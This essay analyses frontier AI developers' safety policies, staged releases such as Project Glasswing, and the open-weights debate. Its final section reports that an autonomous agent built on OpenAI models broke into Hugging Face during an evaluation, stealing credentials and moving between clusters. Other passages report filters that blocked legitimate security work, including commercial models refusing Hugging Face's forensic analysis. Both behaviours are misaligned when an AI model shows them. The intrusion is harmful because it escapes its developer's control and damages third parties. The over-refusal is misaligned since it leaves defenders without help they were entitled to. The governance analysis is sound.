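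Calvin's description of the change is accurate. Whether it amounts to a "broken promise" is harder to judge. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. It also had not reached a point where the old text required it to stop. But people wanted the commitment for the situation Anthropic now foresaw, in which stopping would be expensive and rivals would not stop. An employee who joined because of the 2023 text, or a lawmaker who thought legislation could wait, got less protection than the text seemed to offer. Amodei's list does not settle the question, because the company could have made each decision on it differently.

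Version 3.1 made clear that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it did so in November 2026. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

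### Who decides at Anthropic now

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, relies on disclosure rather than on the pause in earlier versions. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research than the models in earlier reports. It must describe the evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

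Companies can be candid in these reports. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the main argument's claims with a level of confidence for each. One claim is that a model with severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning harmful aims that show up across most of its behaviour, is "very unlikely", and another is that Anthropic's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model did exist.

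Anthropic's own experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make the final decision on any development or release that depends on it. Afterwards, they send the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors.

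When Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by its models' low marginal risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This exception seems sensible, since almost any developer can point to a rival and say that the danger exists anyway.

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the Trust's consent to the reviewers it chooses. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed and can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details, but they cannot block a release. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending the report, and it may already have acted by then.

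At least 200 employees must also receive the full report, and staff can anonymously flag suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports the outcome of one goal. In February 2026, the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific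 enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, which is a point in its favour, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

The August Risk Report also disclosed a serious failure. According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an Argentine news report, the biological filters were off for some traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. This affected about 50,000 people and roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the exchanges again and found 1,197 conversations that might be worrying. It reviewed by hand those that were not tests of its own defences and found no clear case of significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its risk estimate, because a safeguard it had believed was active had been off for months.

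For almost a year, Anthropic did not know that part of its main biological safeguard was missing. This weakens the argument that developers know best what is happening inside their own systems, although they are still better placed to know than anyone else. The public learned of the fault because the policy requires Anthropic to report on its safeguards, and a company with no such rule could have fixed it quietly.

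### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest to measure and the most recently disputed. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress in AI.

The policy defines dramatic acceleration as twice the normal rate of progress, or two normal years of progress in one. Suppose a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

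On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with Anthropic's other documents. The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, had stated that the model itself did not appear to meet the threshold.

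The two statements are compatible, and counting forecasts makes sense because the research behind a doubling of progress is already complete by the time it appears in a benchmark. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a test result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted research section of the August report and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had published a figure of less than 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. METR thought it plausible that the company had reached the threshold of 2 by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish confidently between 1.97 and 2.

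Anthropic had also revised the definition on 8 July. Under the new wording, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which had proved difficult to define. The change is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when it was close to the threshold, and a threshold set by statute would be much harder for a company to change.

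Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for measures the company set for itself, including keeping detailed logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop. A heavily redacted Risk Report must undergo outside review if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming such a model, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy.

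UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and is considering further changes to the RSP to keep people in control.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI kept a rule that can stop development. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in 2023, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

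Each category has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level could make a new kind of threat possible, and it needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For all three categories, OpenAI also says in the framework that it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

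OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews whether safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not guarantee any particular protective practice. The leadership's power to reject the group's advice supports their argument.

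| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | The company | The company, using threat models that the Safety Advisory Group approves |
| Who decides that a model has crossed one? | The company, on its experts' assessment | The company, on its own evaluations |
| Who signs off on release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust too if marginal risk is a major part of the case | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
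| Who oversees the decision? | The board and the Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who can amend the policy? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and in consultation with the Trust | The company; the Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic design. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection.

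Similar designs can produce very different rules. For self-improvement, OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up, in which a new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, though it measures progress differently. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic must carry out a programme of safety work, while OpenAI must stop development until it has written a standard.

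By November 2026, Anthropic had declared its research threshold met. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, one level short of its Critical threshold. This difference does not show that Anthropic's models were more dangerous, because the companies chose different thresholds and no outside body is responsible for making them comparable.

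### What a Critical rating required of Astra

OpenAI's rule on halting development had its first real test in August 2026, when a model called Astra did well enough in early evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

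OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it had determined whether the model had critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger encryption of the weights and additional monitoring. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities before release.

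The final rating followed on 1 September. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, according to *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a Korean analysis of the announcement. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days after the announcement.

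The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. A Critical rating therefore obliged the company to set a higher standard and meet it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership then decided whether to release the model, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The outside evaluators could influence that decision but had no vote.

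The rating changed how OpenAI handled the model while it was still in development. That supports the developers' argument about speed, since the EU's rules contain no cyber threshold that would have triggered these controls. The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is the weaker point. InfoQ notes that the system card reported a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Monitoring was one of the controls OpenAI had strengthened, so an independent judge might have wanted more time.

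GPT-6.2 Astra received the same Critical cyber rating in November. By then OpenAI had a standard for models at that level, so it no longer had to halt while it wrote one.

### Model M under company thresholds

If Model M's developer had adopted Anthropic's current policy, M's results on biological weapons tests would put it over the policy's first weapons threshold. That threshold covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

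The company would then need protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It would run classifiers on requests and answers, exempting only trusted users such as vaccine researchers. It would also pay people to look for jailbreaks and protect the weights against theft. M could go on sale once these protections were in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make that decision without needing approval from anyone outside the company.

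Anthropic's decision to drop the pause makes little difference for M, because the safeguards for this threshold already exist and Anthropic promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. The change would matter more if M could also replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model well enough to defeat even well-resourced groups, but its own commitment is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

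OpenAI's framework would probably rate M High and require security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. The framework compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, which is stricter than a test of marginal risk. If several competitors already sold models as helpful as M, a marginal-risk test might show that M added almost nothing, but M would still be far more useful to a novice than anything from 2021.

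Neither policy would be easy to reconcile with publishing M's weights, because downloaded copies would run without the classifiers.

If the developer later found the filters too expensive, it could change the policy. Under rules like Anthropic's, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the new wording, and the board would vote after consulting the Trust. The company could publish the new version on the day it took effect.

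## The case for release in stages under the developer's control

A capability threshold sets the protections a model needs, but not how widely the model should first be released. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users so that it can find problems while they affect few people.

A developer can publish smaller versions of a model before larger ones, give access to a few chosen customers, or offer the model to everyone with some abilities blocked. It can also return to an earlier stage, unless it has published the weights, as OpenAI did at each stage of GPT-2's release in 2019.

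### GPT-2 and the argument over its danger

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, though it usually needed a few attempts and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company therefore held back the full model and released the smallest of four sizes.

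| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help researchers detect machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

Starting in May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with selected researchers. Four institutions studied whether the models were biased, how to detect their output, how it affected readers, and how terrorists might use it.

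*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing the model, which they attributed to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and staff found no clear sign of anyone sharing malicious code.

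The outside research was less comforting. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed, in tests with four ideologies, that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. On a site with a million genuine posts a day, a detector that misjudged 5% of them would label 50,000 as fake.

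One result did favour releasing the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the largest version already public. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

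That conclusion was fair but narrow, because a company that monitors public forums learns most about amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups, which had the most resources to misuse the model, were much harder to observe.

The delay also depended on other people choosing not to release similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. One student in Munich decided not to publish a copy after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

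Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Some suspected a publicity stunt, since OpenAI had let selected news outlets try the model it was withholding from everyone else (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, called the approach counterproductive. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they weren't confident the model's good uses would outnumber its bad ones.

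Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made a more detailed case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a virus doesn't stop it from infecting you, so society has to restrict access. But a faked photograph loses much of its power once everyone knows how easy it is to fake one, so the best defence is publicity. Zhang put GPT-2 in the deceptive group and thought withholding it would slow research without improving safety. At most, Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

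Zhang was probably right about GPT-2, although OpenAI could not have known in February how little misuse it would find. The nine-month wait held researchers back somewhat, but they had the smaller versions in the meantime. Zhang's distinction is also a good guide to when staging is worthwhile. A model that finds unknown software flaws calls for more caution than one that writes fluent nonsense, because public awareness does not protect a hospital's server from such flaws.

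### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI later came to see its caution over GPT-2 as excessive. In its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every cognitive task, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, early models were mainly a chance to practise caution. It now expects a series of gradually stronger systems, each similar enough to the one before for the lessons to carry over.

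In iterative deployment, a developer releases successively stronger models and uses what it learns from each to decide on the next. Real users do things that testers didn't think of. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter. Users bombarded it with offensive phrases until it produced offensive tweets of its own, and Microsoft took it down. Regular releases also let the public get used to each new ability, for example by becoming more sceptical of what they read online.

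Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected to the company's account of its history. In posts on X that Nolan reported, he said that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that nobody had based it on a theory of sudden leaps. He worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait, so that a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to hold a model back and would "otherwise, just keep shipping".

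Nolan also quotes Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who thinks iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. A large jump in ability makes experience with the previous model a poor guide to the new one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objects that gradual release can still expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

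These objections matter most for rare but severe harms. A company can improve its filters after a wave of spam, but a pandemic would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. OpenAI partly accepts this point. In a 2025 post, it says that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might then limit them to trusted users or release only tools and results that the model produced.

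Each release also pushes competitors to move faster, because it shows them what is possible and attracts customers and investors they want to keep. In a post on planning for AGI, OpenAI itself lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible costs of deployment and says it would change its plans significantly if the costs outweighed the benefits.

It is hard to tell how large this effect is. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's Mythos model. But frontier models take months to build, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The announcement more likely affected when OpenAI launched its model than whether it built one.

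Limiting access doesn't remove the pressure on competitors, because they can react to an announcement without using the model. Anthropic published Mythos's test scores on the day it introduced the model to a few dozen organisations. Keeping Mythos secret might have reduced that pressure, but software maintainers would have had no warning.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

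A model that finds software flaws can help whoever gets it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out a plan to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose the organisations itself, and offered up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

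Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The increase suggests that Mythos added a great deal to what existing tools could do, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

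Anthropic separately used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the two categories require. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the true number is:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,900

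Fixing them was much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Many reports were only a few weeks old, and the company thought it had missed some unannounced patches. But it also found that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overwhelmed, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The update gives no total for the flaws that partners fixed in their own software.

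The head start is useful only if defenders can repair software faster than attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At least one developer had one sooner, since OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical cyber rating on 1 September.

In the same post, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations where a breach of their software could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO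 and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved users

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable has strict safeguards for general use, while Mythos drops some of them for a small group of partners. When Fable's filters detect a high-risk question about cybersecurity or biology, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

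Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it lacked safeguards robust enough for a general release at this level, and that to its knowledge every other developer did too. The company was trying to build filters that were both strong and precise, which is difficult because a defender testing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it may type the same request. Anthropic gave up much of the precision in Fable's filters, which blocked security work that had both helpful and harmful uses. An Anthropic manager acknowledged to Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the filters would block some legitimate work.

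Developers can adjust such a filter after launch. Anthropic later loosened Fable's biology safeguards so they would block fewer harmless questions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version. Anthropic also had to disable both models temporarily after the government's order in June.

In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's results without giving access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service for business customers. Customers submit their own code, Mythos searches it, and they get a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never write to Mythos directly, so they cannot ask it to build an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, with patching as one of three priorities.

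Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos itself through one of them. The original Glasswing members are moving to the highest level.

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Usual limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
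| Red Team | Authorised attempts to break into systems, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants for the lowest level prove their identity and describe their work. A company applying for Red Team access must also check its employees' backgrounds, control the devices they use, and show evidence of experience, such as professional certificates or a past test report. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do. It can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic decides again.

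OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the programme began in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited scheme for partner organisations. OpenAI later added more levels of access and a model trained specifically for defensive work. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the public got the ordinary model, verified defenders got a version with relaxed filters, and a smaller group doing authorised break-in tests got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest requests.

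OpenAI illustrates the difference with a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses when asked to demonstrate an attack, and offers to write a scanner that checks whether a site is vulnerable. The version for verified users builds a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it. Security teams need this demonstration to confirm that a patch works, but criminals could use it too, so OpenAI verifies users before giving them this version.

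### Who gets protected first

Glasswing benefits many people beyond its members. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Giving Mythos to everyone in April would have helped more defenders, but it would also have helped attackers before the first patches were ready. Starting with the most widely used software was a sensible way to protect as many people as possible.

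The objection is that a private company decided whose software came first. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access and that security companies, which used to compete on staff and data, now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so their early access may have given them an advantage over rivals that had to wait. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose its partners for commercial reasons, since these companies also run software that billions of people depend on. But excluded competitors had no independent body they could ask to review the decision.

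Anthropic has a commercial interest in the arrangement too. Axios points out that selective access lets both developers earn money from their most dangerous models while keeping them away from attackers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that no regulator could have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos at the time. It calls Anthropic's decision to do so reasonable but warns that the next company might choose differently.

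Restricting access can also fail. Just Security mentions reports from April that unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models. A leak of the weights would have been permanent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

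Anthropic replies that it always meant the restriction to be temporary. Access began with about 50 organisations, grew to roughly 200 in two months, and is now open to applications from individual researchers. Anthropic says hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, and it has offered results from Mythos to customers it would not trust with the model. It also had to act quickly, because waiting for a public selection process would have used up part of the head start.

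That is a strong argument for letting Anthropic choose users in the first few weeks, but a weaker one for letting it keep choosing. The company partly agrees, since its April announcement suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose early users, partly because testers might otherwise hide embarrassing results for fear of losing access. Toh and Jain would also have public bodies, rather than developers, decide who may use the most capable systems. Under either plan, the developer could still run the servers and cut off abusers within minutes.

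### Model M in stages

Model M's danger is biological, so a head start helps defenders less. Mozilla can send a patch to Firefox users in days, but nobody can immunize a population that quickly. Vaccine researchers might benefit from early access, but M's developer would use the stages mainly to test its filters.

The developer might first give access to M to its own staff and a few biosecurity specialists, who would try to get dangerous help from it despite the filters. Next, it could admit several thousand ordinary customers and count how often the filters blocked harmless questions from students and doctors. If the results were good, it could open M to everyone, with the filters sending risky biology questions to a weaker model, and let verified researchers apply for fewer restrictions.

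A quiet trial would not prove that M was safe. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to misuse it. The chance that a trial with 5,000 users includes at least one such person is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 5%

If M then gained a million users, the company should expect about ten attackers among them. Vetting the early customers would probably make it even less likely that they included an attacker. The company would therefore learn more about misuse from the specialists' attempts to defeat the filters than from the absence of incidents among early customers.

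The five questions have these answers for M:

1. **Who sets the threshold?** The company decides what it must see at one stage before it opens the next. It may not write this down in advance.
2. **Who measures the model against it?** The company does, using test results and records of how people use M. The outside specialists see only what it lets them test.
3. **Who decides what follows?** The company chooses the users, the order in which they get access, and which requests the filters block.
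4. **Who can reverse that decision?** The company can cut off one user or close an entire stage while it alone holds the weights. It cannot take back instructions that M has already given someone. A rejected applicant can only ask the company to reconsider.
5. **Who can change the rule?** The company can rewrite its access terms whenever it likes, within the limits of its contracts and the law.

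## The case for users: models released with open weights

If Anthropic denies a security researcher access to Mythos, the researcher can only apply to Anthropic again. When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it without applying, and the developer cannot cut them off.

Supporters of open weights think people who rely on AI should be able to control it themselves, but releasing the weights gives criminals the same control it gives hospitals.

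### What the developer hands over

Publishing a model's weights is a single, irreversible decision. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examined the model's cyber skills. They could publish their findings but had no power to stop the release.

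A developer can attach a licence that forbids some uses, but may be unable to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military projects despite an explicit ban in the licence. They also warn that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it for a harmless task, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

The developer usually keeps the training data, along with the staff and computing it needs to build the next model. Running a large model is also expensive. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Beam, an American open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

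Many users rent an open model from a hosting company. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A host can monitor and filter requests much as a developer does, but no host controls every copy, so a customer who dislikes one company's terms can take the same model to another.

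### The July 2026 letter

The technology industry made its case for open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter led by Microsoft and dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

The signatories worry that a few companies could control the technology on which everyone else builds. With open weights, a startup or university can adapt an advanced model without training one itself or paying frontier prices for every task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

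Open weights spread power over existing models more than the power to build new ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that favours open release, accepts that only a few well-funded companies may be able to build frontier models, and that they may release them openly only for a time. Meta was long the best-known American advocate of open weights, but the research group Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model, launched in April 2026, as available only through an API.

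Customers also want protection from a supplier that changes its terms or disappears. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly this can happen. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. At a summit that month, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. A company with its own copy of an open model would have kept working. AISI adds that no provider can change or retire such a copy. This part of the letter is hard to dispute, because a company that has the file doesn't depend on anyone's promise to keep supplying it.

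The signatories also argue that outsiders can make open models safer by inspecting them. Someone with the weights can study a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and AISI says some of its own safety research requires this. But researchers cannot reliably determine a model's goals from its weights, and finding a fault doesn't fix the copies already in use. Most users of open-source software eventually install the fixes volunteers write, but someone who wants a model for an attack has no reason to install a safer version.

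Many of the signatories have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many signatories want to limit Anthropic's and OpenAI's market power. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but a hospital still benefits from not depending on one supplier.

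### An intrusion at Hugging Face

The letter's remaining argument is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. A company had published an example a week before the letter appeared.

Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used AI to investigate. Its staff wanted models to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events and separate real damage from decoys.

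Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. GLM-5.2 did the forensic work, while staff contained the intrusion by closing the flaws, replacing credentials and rebuilding the affected machines.

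Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attacker was a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI (2026) says the intrusion happened during a model evaluation. So one closed developer had lost control of its own systems, another's safeguards had blocked the victim's requests, and the victim had got help from an open Chinese model.

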